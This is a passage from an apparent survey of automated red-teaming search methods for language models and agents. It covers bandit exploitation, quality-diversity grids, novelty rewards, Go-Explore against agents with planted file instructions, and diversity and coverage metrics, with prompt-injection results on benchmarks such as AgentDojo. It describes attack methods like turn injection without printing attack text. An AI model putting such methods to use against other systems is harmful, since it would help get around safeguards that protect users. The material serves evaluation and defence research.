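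Some exploitation increased coverage, measured as the number of different requests found, but further exploitation reduced it. Random choice hardly ever repeated a request but succeeded in only 9% of trials. At λ = 1, the search had 77% more successes than random choice. About 15% of them repeated a request, but the search still found 53% more different requests. At λ = 0.01, it had nearly three times as many successes as at λ = 1, but fewer than one in four of them produced a new request, and the number of different requests was 20% lower.

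This is consistent with the earlier bandit calculations, in which a few strategies shared a large budget and an even split gave each one plenty of attempts. Here the search has only 10,000 trials for 670 million pairs, most of which fail, so learning which regions are hopeless frees trials for the rest. The 500 fresh candidates in each trial and the ban on repeating successful pairs also limit how far the search can narrow.

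Many of the 50,500 requests may ask for nearly the same thing, so different requests don't necessarily represent different failure modes. At λ = 0.01, the 1,052 successful requests were much more similar to one another than the random search's 864, so they may cover fewer subjects. Zymet and colleagues found that the exploiting search concentrated on productive areas as the run went on, while the diversity of the exploratory search stayed stable. However, average diversity could stay stable even if a search lost a small group of unusual failures.

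The range of tactics narrowed much less. On Mistral-7B, the exploiting search used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes. Zymet and colleagues suggest that their targets are defended more against certain kinds of request than against certain kinds of tactic. Variety improved when each instruction contained three tactics instead of one. With three tactics, the exploiting search found 3,663 different requests on Mistral-7B, more than the 3,021 that the exploratory search found with one.

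### Breadth without depth

A search can also miss failures by spreading its attempts too thinly. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in which an adaptive attacker had 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacker failed in 60% of the scenarios when it could use any technique, but in only 36% when it had to use turn injection, which imitates the structure of a conversation.

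The general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios, and the attacker restricted to turn injection broke 64%. So in at least 24% of the scenarios, turn injection worked but the general attacker found no successful attack, even though it could also use that technique.

A rough calculation shows how spreading attempts thinly could cause this. If all scenarios were alike and attempts were independent, breaking 64% of scenarios in 150 attempts each would imply a success rate of about 0.7% per attempt. Dividing 150 attempts evenly among 34 techniques would include turn injection, the most damaging one, but give it only four or five attempts and about a 3% chance of success.

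The general attacker may instead have settled early on a worse technique, which would be a failure of exploitation. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Google may also have chosen turn injection because it was already known to work well, and an evaluator facing a new target would not have that knowledge.

AutoPI's sweep gives more direct evidence that depth helps. With one line per sub-technique, its successes covered 26 techniques and 54 sub-techniques. Allowing three rewrites of each failed line raised these figures to 31 and 78. Exploitation increased coverage here because the search refined every sub-technique, not only the successful ones.

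Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as a minimum. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best possible attacker restricted to technique class c. An evaluation that tests only some classes reports the lowest R_c among those, which can only be equal to or higher than the lowest among all classes:

min R_c over tested classes ≥ min R_c over all classes

Searching a class with too little depth causes a second error by overestimating that class's R_c. Even the 36% survival rate for turn injection is an upper limit, since a stronger attacker might have broken more scenarios.

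Searching all 34 techniques deeply, with 150 attempts per technique on each of the 949 AgentDojo scenarios, would take about 4.8 million attempts. At AutoPI's rate, that would use around 800 GPU-hours, about 16 times as many as the full sweep.

### The unknown total

None of these experiments used a target whose failures were all known in advance, so we don't know what share of the failures each search missed. If ASPIRE's target had 100 vulnerabilities, the exploit-only search found 24% of them and the explore-only search found 81%. If it had 1,000, they found 2.4% and 8.1%. The ratio is the same, but with 1,000 vulnerabilities the explore-only search would have missed almost as many as the exploit-only one.

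AutoPI has a fixed list of 132 sub-techniques, but nobody knows how many of them could work on the target. The list also leaves out attacks that combine sub-techniques, and there are 8,646 possible pairs alone. The search requested only one sub-technique per injection, although Damianakis and Psounis note that a typical hand-collected template combines three techniques. Zymet and colleagues likewise can't know how many of their 50,500 requests the target would answer if the search found the right tactic.

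The evidence is weakest for well-defended models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target in the AutoPI experiments, the sweep and seed refinement each broke six of 97 scenarios, and the stock seed alone broke four. The sweep's successes covered nine techniques and seed refinement's covered five, but one or two more successes could change that comparison.

### When exploitation is the right choice

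Exploitation is useful when a single success can answer the question. If a developer claims that a defence stops prompt injection, it is sensible to test the claim by concentrating attacks on the defence's most promising weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports tests of 12 published defences. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A broad search with a few untuned attempts per technique might not have disproved the original claims.

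Exploitation also suits a tester who has a good seed and wants to break as many scenarios as possible. The AgentDojo seed was written for that benchmark, and it broke none of the 41 scenarios on IPI Arena. With up to 529 attempts each, refining the seed broke 12 of those scenarios and the sweep broke 14. The sweep also covered slightly more techniques at an equal sample size. These margins are small, but they give no reason to prefer exploitation when the seed is weak.

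Exploitation is riskier when a developer plans to train on the resulting attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment that added attacks clustered on two templates to a model's safety training. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

A tester who needs both a high success rate and broad coverage can divide the budget. Damianakis and Psounis suggest refining a strong seed until new successes become rare and then starting a sweep, though they haven't tested that schedule. On AgentDojo, a tester looking for new techniques could switch after about 100 attempts per scenario, because the seed search found no new ones after that.

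## Which search methods look for rare failures on purpose?

A sweep over a taxonomy of strategies tries each one regardless of earlier results, so none is skipped. Other methods use earlier results to direct attempts toward areas the search has barely covered, rather than areas where it has already succeeded. These methods measure coverage in different ways, and with each measure the search can still neglect some kinds of failure.

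### A grid of failures

*Quality-diversity* algorithms, which come from evolutionary computation, search for a collection of solutions that are each good and also differ from one another. One of them, MAP-Elites (2015), keeps a grid called an archive, where each cell holds the best solution of one kind. It compares a new solution only with the one already in its cell.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this to red-teaming. Their grid crosses ten categories of harm with ten styles of attack, which makes 100 cells. Each iteration works like this:

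1. The program picks a random prompt from the archive and a different cell to aim for, preferring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's category and then its style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target answers the new prompt.
4. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt with the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

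Unlike a bandit, Rainbow Teaming gives a cell fewer attempts once its prompt works, because step 1 favours the weak ones.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the archive's 100 prompts worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Since each prompt has its own cell, these success rates also measure coverage of the grid, though they probably overstate it a little. The program chooses the cell before the prompt exists and doesn't check whether the finished prompt belongs there (AutoPI's attacker often left out the sub-technique it was asked to use). GPT-4, which produced the percentages, also judged only whether an answer was unsafe, not whether it was unsafe in the cell's category.

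Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote each prompt only within its own cell. Both did worse against Llama 2 7B. An attack in one category can evidently be a useful starting point for an attack in another, so a search that drops a weak category may also miss attacks in other categories.

The grid doesn't help find failures outside its categories, and it hides failures that share a cell. Suppose modes A and D from the toy example fall in the same cell. The search will almost certainly find A first, since A is 1,000 times as likely per attempt. Step 1 then sends fewer attempts to that cell because its prompt already works. Even if the search finds D, the archive keeps only one of the two. *RainbowPlus* (2025) also criticises the limit of one prompt per cell for restricting diversity.

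A finer grid would separate more modes but leave less of the budget for each cell. Crossing AutoPI's 132 sub-techniques with ten categories of harm would give 1,320 cells, so a run of 2,000 iterations would average about 1.5 per cell.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use a similar MAP-Elites grid to train several specialised attackers instead of collecting prompts. They reward the attackers for producing the requested combination of harm and style, and store training examples in the grid so that common kinds of attack don't crowd out rare ones. They report that this improves grid coverage by 27.63%, and a score combining quality and coverage by 25.97%, compared with earlier training methods. Those methods weren't designed to fill the grid, so some advantage here is expected.

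### Groups without a preset grid

A search can also form its categories as it goes. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) group similar prompts into "species" and usually pick a species at random before choosing prompts from it to rewrite. A small species can therefore be picked as often as a large one. If a species keeps supplying prompts without improving its best score, the program freezes it, which is a form of pruning.

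The groups depend heavily on how the program measures similarity. Shelar and Desell compared two measures, one based on embeddings and the other on a model that judges whether one text implies another. When they combined the second measure with a method that links neighbouring prompts into chains, a few large groups absorbed prompts on unrelated topics. Each prompt in a chain resembles the next, but the first and third may have little in common. A rare kind of attack that gets chained to a common one no longer gets its own turn.

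Each configuration ran ten times, with 2,000 attempts per run. The highest-scoring prompts became less varied in every configuration, and having more species did not reliably increase their variety. Protecting species from each other evidently doesn't stop the best prompts from converging.

### Why rewards for novelty fade

Curiosity-driven red teaming (Hong et al., 2024) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning with extra rewards for new wording and new meaning. The reward for new meaning is high if a test's embedding is, on average, unlike those of all the tests the attacker has written so far.

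Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, show why this reward stops working. Suppose the attacker has written t tests and then nearly copies its latest one. Similarity runs from −1 to 1, and the copy adds only one item to the average, so the reward changes by an amount Δ with

(ε − 2)/(t + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ ε/(t + 1)

where ε is close to zero for a near-copy. The penalty for repetition shrinks towards zero as the history grows. For example, take an unusual attack whose average similarity to 10,000 earlier tests is 0.2. One copy raises the average by only 0.00008, and it takes 10,000 copies to raise it to 0.6. The attacker can find one outlier and repeat it while still collecting most of the novelty reward.

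Zhao and colleagues' method, DiveR-CT, compares each test with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Once the history contains 16 near-copies of a test, all its neighbours are copies, so the novelty reward is close to its minimum however long the history is.

DiveR-CT also changes the reward for success. Earlier methods rewarded the attacker more for replies that the classifier scored as more toxic. DiveR-CT only requires the average score to reach a threshold. Training raises the weight on success when the average is too low and lowers it when the average is high enough, so the attacker can optimize for variety. In the main experiments, the attacker and target were both copies of a small GPT-2 model. The diversity score below estimates the effective number of different meanings among the successful attacks, so a higher score means more variety.

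| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 88.5% | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, less weight on success | 44.4% | 0.083 |
| Curiosity with 16 nearest neighbours | 48.1% | 0.102 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.128 |

The nearest-neighbour rule probably accounts for only part of the gain. At a threshold of 0.7, DiveR-CT scored 0.123 with 16 neighbours and 0.117 with the whole history, a difference smaller than the standard error. The derivation is sound, but the problem had little effect on the attackers in these experiments once the success threshold was in place.

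A novelty reward encourages the attacker to write kinds of test it has rarely written, but this doesn't help it find failures that take many similar tests to appear. If one kind of test triggers a failure 0.2% of the time, 16 near-copies have only a 3% chance of triggering it, and by then the attacker already earns more reward for trying a different kind.

The reward also depends on which responses the judge classifies as failures. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a classifier with more categories, DiveR-CT found cybersecurity attacks absent from the main experiments. Their examples include a polite refusal from Llama 2 that the original classifier scored as 79% toxic. A search that rewards variety will collect different mistakes by the judge as readily as different failures of the target.

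### Sampling in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet is a model trained to produce outputs with probability proportional to their reward, rather than to maximise the average reward. GFlowNet attackers should therefore keep producing moderately successful tests as well as the best ones.

In the earlier example of four strategies that work 90%, 60%, 30% and 2% of the time, a GFlowNet attacker would give them 49%, 33%, 16% and 1% of its attempts if each contained equally many tests and the reward were the success rate. A tester would then need about 13,600 attempts for a 95% chance of a success from the weakest strategy, compared with about a million after reward maximisation at β = 0.1 and only 600 before any training. Proportional sampling therefore neglects weak strategies less than reward maximisation does, but still more than the untrained attacker. Sharpening the reward before training would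 shift more attempts back to the strongest strategies.

Zhao and colleagues raise another objection, about a GFlowNet attacker that starts from 3,003 toxic prompts. They argue that matching probabilities to rewards does not push the attacker toward kinds of attack missing from those prompts.

### Predicting failures from similar tests

Lee and colleagues' Bayesian red teaming uses a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to choose which inputs to try from a large pool. After some random attempts, the model predicts the score of every untried input from the scores of similar inputs, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The search then favours inputs that could score highly, but penalises those that share wording with successes it has already found. It adjusts this penalty to keep the successes varied.

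In one experiment, each search method had 20,000 attempts against the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, using a pool of a million machine-written messages. Random choice succeeded in 0.8% of attempts, which suggests that about 8,000 messages in the pool would have worked. Random choice would find about 160 of them. The Bayesian search succeeded in 10.3% of attempts, so it found about 2,060, or roughly a quarter of the estimated total, after trying 2% of the pool. A version that also edits words succeeded in 39.1% of attempts, and its successes were slightly less repetitive than those of random choice.

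Lee and colleagues then removed every message that looked offensive by itself. Choosing at random from the rest succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 15.6% for a version that edited messages and also used each message's offensiveness score.

The model finds rare failures efficiently if they resemble each other. It gives a low prediction for an isolated failure surrounded by harmless messages, so the search usually tests messages near known successes instead. The three-quarters of working messages that the basic search missed could include many isolated failures, though the experiment doesn't show what they were.

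### Two search trees in ProbeLLM

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, explicitly divide the budget between new topics and known weak spots. They look for wrong answers to questions with a checkable solution, not for harmful replies, but the allocation problem is the same. The search, ProbeLLM, works at two scales:

- **Macro.** The program groups earlier questions by meaning, shows the generator a typical question from each group and asks for one on a different topic.
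- **Micro.** The generator makes small changes to an existing question to see whether related ones also fail.

Each has its own tree of questions. The search uses a UCB rule based on failure rates to choose a tree, and then to move down it to the question it will build on.

This is where the method departs from its stated aim. Huang and colleagues want a search that finds many different failure modes with several examples of each, and they suggest scoring it by

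U = Σ min(n_k, m)

where n_k is the number of failures in mode k and m is a cap. With a cap of five, 50 failures of one mode earn 5 points and five failures in each of ten modes earn 50. But the search doesn't use this score. Its UCB rule counts a repeated failure as much as a new one, and the accompanying proof shows only that the failure rate approaches that of the best region. If new topics produce fewer wrong answers than variations on old ones, Macro gets a smaller share.

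Macro's share of the 100 attempts on each benchmark ranged from 27% to 82% when GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and was as low as 12% when Llama-3.3-70B wrote them. Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the split and the error rate, which leaves open how the split affects the number of failure modes found.

After the search, a clustering program groups the failures into modes and labels the rest as noise. Between 31.7% and 50.5% of the failures were labeled as noise, depending on the target. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 150 failures formed 11 modes and about 150 more were noise. Some of the noise is presumably one-off errors, but a rare failure mode would look the same if the search had found only one or two examples of it.

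In the toy example, mode C has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in ProbeLLM's 500 attempts per target, but only an 8% chance of appearing at least three times. If a cluster needs three members, the smallest minimum Huang and colleagues tested, the report will usually omit C even when the search has found it. An evaluator could avoid much of this loss by also reading the failures left out of the clusters as noise.

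### Returning to saved states

Go-Explore is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for problems where success is rare and gives little warning. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted it to test an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, with planted instructions in files the agent could read. The search has four steps:

1. Save the agent's starting state in an archive.
2. Pick a saved state, preferring those with few visits.
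3. Restore the agent to exactly that state and try a batch of different actions from there.
4. Save any resulting state that is new, then return to step 2.

This search keeps any new state, even when a poor intermediate score would lead TAP to discard the branch, so a long attack can survive several unpromising steps. Which states it keeps depends on the *signature*, the rule for deciding whether two states are the same. With a signature based only on the tools the agent used, 96% of attack intents ended in the same archive cell, because the agent refused them all without using a tool. A signature that also includes the user's messages separates those refusals, but may fill the archive with trivial variations.

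Bhatt and colleagues ran both signatures with five random seeds. They counted detector alerts as "findings", but between 70% and 90% of alerts across the experiments were false.

| Signature | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Tools, arguments, messages and outputs | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

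On seed 42, the fuller signature produced 16 alerts and the other produced 2. The paper's headline wrongly presents this eightfold difference between signatures as a spread between seeds. Across seeds, the fuller signature produced between 0 and 16 alerts. Without seed 42, each signature produced seven alerts in total, so that seed accounts for the whole difference between their averages.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest that averages settle after three or four seeds, but warn that they checked only one order. That order begins with the outlier, seed 42. If seed 42 came last, the average for the fuller signature would be 1.75 after four seeds and 4.6 after the fifth.

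They also report that bonus rewards for steps towards an attack hurt the search. With the fuller signature, adding the bonuses cut the alerts from 16 to 1 and the agent's tool calls from 84 to 7. This comparison used only seed 42, and the other four seeds had produced between 0 and 4 alerts without bonuses. Neither run contained a verified attack, so the drop in alerts was not a loss of real attacks. In another comparison, the bonuses raised the number of alerts from 2 to 18, still without a verified attack. Bonuses could plausibly lead the search towards false alarms, but these counts are too small to establish that reward shaping generally does harm.

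The evidence on independent searches is a little more useful. A single 180-second search with all the enhancements found five verified attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler 60-second searches, each with a different strategy, found two attacks in total, each of a different type. In a larger experiment without an injection filter, 20 searches with different seeds found four types of attack. Running 100 searches raised the number of attacks to 54 but added no new type. With the filter on, even 100 searches found only one type.

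The paper's comparison table also has rows for manual red-teaming, random fuzzing and static analysis. Bhatt and colleagues based those rows on what they consider typical in the literature and did not run the methods, so the study can't show whether Go-Explore is better than any of them.

### Power schedules from fuzzing

Software fuzzers identify rarely tested behaviour by recording which path each input takes through the program's code. When an input reaches a new path, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed to modify. A *power schedule* sets how many modified versions of each seed to try.

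AFLFast, which Marcel Böhme and colleagues published in 2016, started from the observation that most generated inputs take the same few common paths. Its main schedule gives a seed

energy = min((α/β) · 2ˢ / f, M)

Here f is the number of inputs that have taken the seed's path, s is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen the seed, α is the energy the original fuzzer would give it, β is a constant and M is a cap. If 16,000 inputs have taken one path and 16 another, the rarer path's seed gets 1,000 times the energy, other things being equal and before the cap. The energy also doubles each time the fuzzer returns to a seed, so the fuzzer makes a few tries at first and more while the path stays rare.

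In 24-hour tests, AFLFast exposed three previously unreported vulnerabilities that the original fuzzer, AFL, missed, and exposed six others about seven times as fast as AFL did. It also produced at least ten times as many unique crashes, though one bug can cause many unique crashes.

Entropic (Böhme and colleagues, 2020) uses Shannon entropy to estimate how much new information the fuzzer can still get from a seed. If all the changed versions of a seed behave the same, its entropy is zero. If they spread evenly over four behaviours, its entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the seed gets more energy. Experiments on more than 250 open-source programs showed a substantial gain in efficiency. Like Good-UCB, Entropic favours sources that may still produce something new, but it can use evidence from behaviour that isn't a failure.

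Red-teaming lacks that last property. A fuzzer records the code path of every input, including those that don't crash, while a red team often sees only a refusal. A language model also runs nearly the same code for every prompt, so code paths reveal little. A substitute for them would have to recur often enough to be counted, vary between kinds of behaviour and have some connection with failures.

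For agents, the sequence of tool calls is the closest match. It is easy to record and is where the harm happens, but it can't distinguish between refusals that involve no tools. For chatbots, a tester could group replies by meaning, but would again have to choose a similarity measure. A developer could also group the model's internal activations. Because these are lists of continuous numbers, a fine division would put almost every prompt on its own path, and a coarse one would put them all on the same path. With random sampling, the same prompt can also take different paths on different runs.

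Even a good substitute would leave a gap that ordinary fuzzing also has. Some bugs lie on common paths but need one unusual value to trigger them, and a schedule that favours rare paths spends less effort looking for them. The equivalent in an agent would be a familiar sequence of tool calls that turns harmful only when an email has a particular recipient.

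## Do diversity metrics measure coverage?

A diversity score measures how much the recorded tests differ from one another, not how much of a partition they cover, so diversity can rise while coverage falls. Researchers still often report the score as evidence that a search explored widely. *OpenRT* (2026), an open-source red-teaming framework, links higher diversity scores to "more comprehensive coverage of the vulnerability space".

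### What each metric rewards

*Self-BLEU* measures how much wording a set of tests shares. It compares each test with the others using BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in reference texts, and averages the results. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a persona-driven red-teaming method, uses 1 − self-BLEU as its main diversity score, to match earlier red-teaming work. New wording raises this score whether or not the idea is new.

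*Mean embedding distance*, the basis of Tava's Attack Diversity Retention, is the average distance between the embeddings of every pair of tests. It rises as tests differ more in meaning, as far as the embedding model represents meaning, but each new kind of test raises it less. If a sample contains m equally common and completely different kinds of test, the average distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from two kinds to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

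Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure without this problem. The user picks a similarity function and fills an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair of items, where identical items score 1. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of different items. It is 1 if all n items are identical and n if no two have anything in common, and it doubles when the number of equally common kinds doubles.

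The remaining metrics need each failure to have a label. If pₖ is the share of failures in mode k, and the partition has K modes, then

normalised Shannon entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Normalised entropy reaches 1 when the failures are spread evenly over all K modes. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two failures drawn at random belong to different modes. Both are higher when the failures are spread more evenly, but coverage counts a mode once whether the search hit it once or a thousand times.

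### Two searches with opposite rankings

Suppose a partition has four modes and two searches each find 100 failures. The skewed search finds 97 in one mode and one in each of the other three. The even search finds 50 in each of two modes. The skewed search's entropy is −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.168, or 0.12 after dividing by ln 4.

| Measure | Skewed search (97-1-1-1) | Even search (50-50) |
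|---|---|---|
| Modes found | 4 | 2 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Vendi score | 1.18 | 2.00 |

The Vendi scores are based on the assumption that tests for the same mode are identical and tests for different modes have nothing in common, so the eigenvalues are the shares pₖ.

The skewed search scores higher on the count and the coverage figure, and the even search scores higher on the other three metrics. If the tester divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of modes found, instead of the number of modes in the partition, the even search scores the maximum of 1.00 even though it misses half the modes.

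The skewed search is clearly better if the tester needs a list of weaknesses, but the even search could be better for training data, where a single example of a mode may not be enough. ProbeLLM's capped count, with a cap of five failures per mode, gives the even search 10 points and the skewed search 8.

He et al. report both entropy and Gini–Simpson for ASPIRE. They argue that entropy heavily penalises a search for omitting rare categories, and that Gini–Simpson shows whether a few easy vulnerabilities dominate. Entropy is more sensitive to rare modes than Gini–Simpson, but its penalty for missing one is small. A mode with share p adds p ln(1/p) to the entropy, and this term shrinks towards zero as p does. If a search finds the toy target's modes A to D in proportion to their usual rates, its normalised entropy is 0.385, compared with 0.380 if it misses D.

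Distributions as lopsided as the skewed search's occur in practice. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) computes the effective number of defects behind a fuzzer's bug reports as 1/Σ pₖ². The values range from 1.03 to 2.12, far below the number of distinct defects. The same formula gives 1.06 for the skewed search.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting to the Vendi score called the order, q, and low orders give rare items more weight. For the two searches here, the score becomes (Σ pₖ^q)^(1/(1−q)). The skewed search scores higher at q = 0.1 (3.25 to 2) but lower at q = 0.5 (1.65 to 2). The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, so the ranking reverses within the recommended range.

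### Changing the text without changing the attack

Wen and colleagues trained versions of the attacker RL-Hammer with different diversity rewards and used several metrics to measure how similar the resulting attacks were. Lower scores mean more variety.

| Diversity reward | Word overlap (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a language model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
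| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Low embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Low similarity according to the language model | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Low word overlap and embedding similarity | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |
| The harmful goals, with no attack added | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |

Each reward improved the score it was based on, but when the researchers read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy repeated. The attacker rewarded for low word overlap changed capital letters and swapped words, and the embedding similarity of its attacks rose. The attacker rewarded for low embedding similarity put an irrelevant question in front of the same core instruction. Using a language model to judge diversity did not help, because it rated these attacks as almost completely different.

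The two rewards together lowered embedding similarity to 0.18, while the bare goals scored 0.27 despite being quite different from one another. By this measure, one strategy with varied padding looked more diverse than the goals themselves.

A search is less likely to exploit the diversity score if the score doesn't guide it, but irrelevant features of the text can still distort the score. Two attacks that use the same trick can score as different because their goals involve different topics. Damianakis and Psounis therefore replaced goals, names and account numbers with placeholders before computing embeddings. Tava's length adjustment compares pairs of attacks only with pairs of similar length.

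The metrics still disagree after these corrections. In samples of 98 successes from AutoPI, the sweep without rewrites had a slightly larger mean embedding distance than seed refinement (0.43 vs. 0.41) but a lower Vendi score (6.7 vs. 8.0). Someone choosing by Vendi score alone would have picked seed refinement, even though the sweep covered more techniques at that sample size.

Beutel and colleagues report the diversity of attacks and of attack styles separately. Because diversity is hard to measure, they also print example attacks for readers to compare. Reading a random sample is an easy check, and Wen and colleagues discovered the problem this way.

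### More successes, more modes

A search with more successes tends to find more modes, so the AutoPI comparison used equal sets of 98. On the toy target, an attacker with a fixed proposal distribution finds an average of 2.0 modes in its first 10 failures, 2.9 in its first 100 and 3.6 in its first 1,000. Two runs of the same attacker could therefore appear to differ in breadth because one ran longer.

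Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. Their remedy, *rarefaction*, calculates how many species a smaller random sample would contain. If a search has N failures, nᵢ of them in mode i, the expected number of modes in a random k of them is

Σ [1 − C(N − nᵢ, k) / C(N, k)]

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The fraction is the chance that the smaller sample misses mode i.

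Which search ranks higher can depend on k, the number of failures sampled. At k = 10, the sample from the skewed search contains 1.3 modes on average, and the sample from the even search contains almost exactly 2. At k = 50, the averages are 2.5 for the skewed search and 2 for the even search. The ranking reverses at about k = 33, so a comparison at one small k can favour a search that covers fewer modes overall. Reporting the number of modes at several values of k would show the reversal.

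In the AutoPI experiments on AgentDojo, PIMiner averaged 14.3 techniques in sets of eight successes, compared with 10.1 for AutoPI's full sweep. The sweep had more techniques than PIMiner in sets of 60 or more successes.

Comparing searches at equal sample size measures how varied their successes are, but removes the advantage of a search that finds more of them. A red team choosing between two tools usually also needs to know how many modes each finds for the same amount of compute.

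### Who draws the partition and who applies the labels

A coverage figure depends on what it is a fraction of. Wei and colleagues count how many of six threat categories a search activates, so one success in each category gives a full score. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes *union coverage*, the share of a fixed set of prompts that at least one variant of an attack breaks. Two variants that each break half the prompts have a union coverage of 50% if they break the same half and 100% if they break opposite halves. Union coverage is useful for finding which prompts are vulnerable, but an attacker can reach 100% with one strategy. Similarly, Tava's attackers broke every request while their attacks became more alike.

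It is sometimes hard to tell from a paper how many categories were used to normalise an entropy score. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the attacker, He and colleagues report a normalised entropy of 0.903 and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.736 for consequences. ASPIRE found 43 different consequences, but with 43 categories a Gini–Simpson index of 0.736 allows a normalised entropy of at most about 0.67. The two reported figures are consistent with five broad categories. Unless the figures are averages over several runs, the high entropy probably describes an even spread over about five types of harm, which is much less impressive than an even spread over 43.

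Coverage also depends on how failures are labelled, and a single wrong label can fill a cell. If a labeller wrongly reports a technique in 1% of texts that lack it, and a search has 400 successes that all lack it, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets the label. Requiring two of three independent labellers to agree cuts that chance to about 11%. The reduction was probably smaller in the AutoPI study, because its three labellers were calls to the same model and may well make the same mistakes.

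Damianakis and Psounis checked the labels against a reference that one of them had judged without knowing which call produced each label. At the sub-technique level, 89% of a single call's labels were correct, and the call found 87% of the reference labels. The calls agreed less about sub-techniques than about broad classes, so the partition that separates the most kinds of attack also has the least reliable labels.

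Measured coverage also depends on the rule for combining labels. AutoDojo's four successes against Claude Haiku 5.5 all used the same text. For that target, a category counted only if all three labellers chose it. They agreed on the technique but disagreed on the sub-technique, so AutoDojo covered one technique and no sub-techniques. By contrast, AgentDojo's stock injection is a single text with a Vendi score of 1.0, but it covers five techniques because it combines them.

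These choices remain even when a program forms the categories. Fuzzers often group crashes by a signature, such as where in the code the crash occurred. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis* warns that signatures can substantially overcount or undercount bugs, and counts root causes instead. It is much harder to tell whether two failures of a language model have the same root cause.

### Trade-offs in Jailbreak-Zero

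Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured four goals on the same attacker and showed how improving one affects the others. Their tests cover the 14 harm policies of the Llama Guard filter. For each policy, an attacker model writes 20,000 tests for Llama 3.1 8B, and a test succeeds only if all five sampled replies break the policy. Besides the average success rate, they report:

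- *coverage*, the share of policies with a success rate above 10%
- *diversity*, the average number of topics among up to 1,000 successful tests per policy, as counted by a clustering program
- *fidelity*, how closely the tests resemble real users' prompts, according to a small language model trained on such prompts

The first row below is the original attacker. The others are changes to its prompting or training.

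| Attacker | Policies covered (of 14) | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Asked to avoid the topic of an earlier success | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Steered towards users' style | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied successes | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successes and user-like tests | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
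| Trained on varied successes and user-like tests | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Topic diversity and policy coverage moved in opposite directions in two comparisons. Training on varied successes produced nearly twice as many topics as ordinary training but covered one fewer policy. Ordinary training covered four more policies than the original attacker but produced slightly fewer topics.

To build the varied training set, Hu and colleagues started with 5,000 successes per policy and repeatedly removed one of the two most similar until 2,000 remained. This nearly doubled the number of topics while lowering the success rate by less than four points. The attacker in the last row beats the original on all four measures, but it doesn't beat ordinary training on success or coverage, so the tester still has to choose between it and ordinary training.

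In this study, "coverage" effectively means the share of policies that are easy to break, so it mostly rises and falls with the success rate. A policy that fails on 1,800 of 20,000 tests (9%) still counts as uncovered. A rare failure would never make a policy count as covered, however serious it was.

The topic count is also imperfect because it depends on how similar two tests must be to share a cluster. A loose setting merges all the tests into one topic, while a strict one tends to give each test its own. Hu and colleagues varied this setting and found that the attacker trained on varied successes always had a higher topic count than the ordinary one, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the number 346. When a policy had fewer than 1,000 successes, they counted topics among all of them, so sample sizes varied.

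### Reading an empty cell

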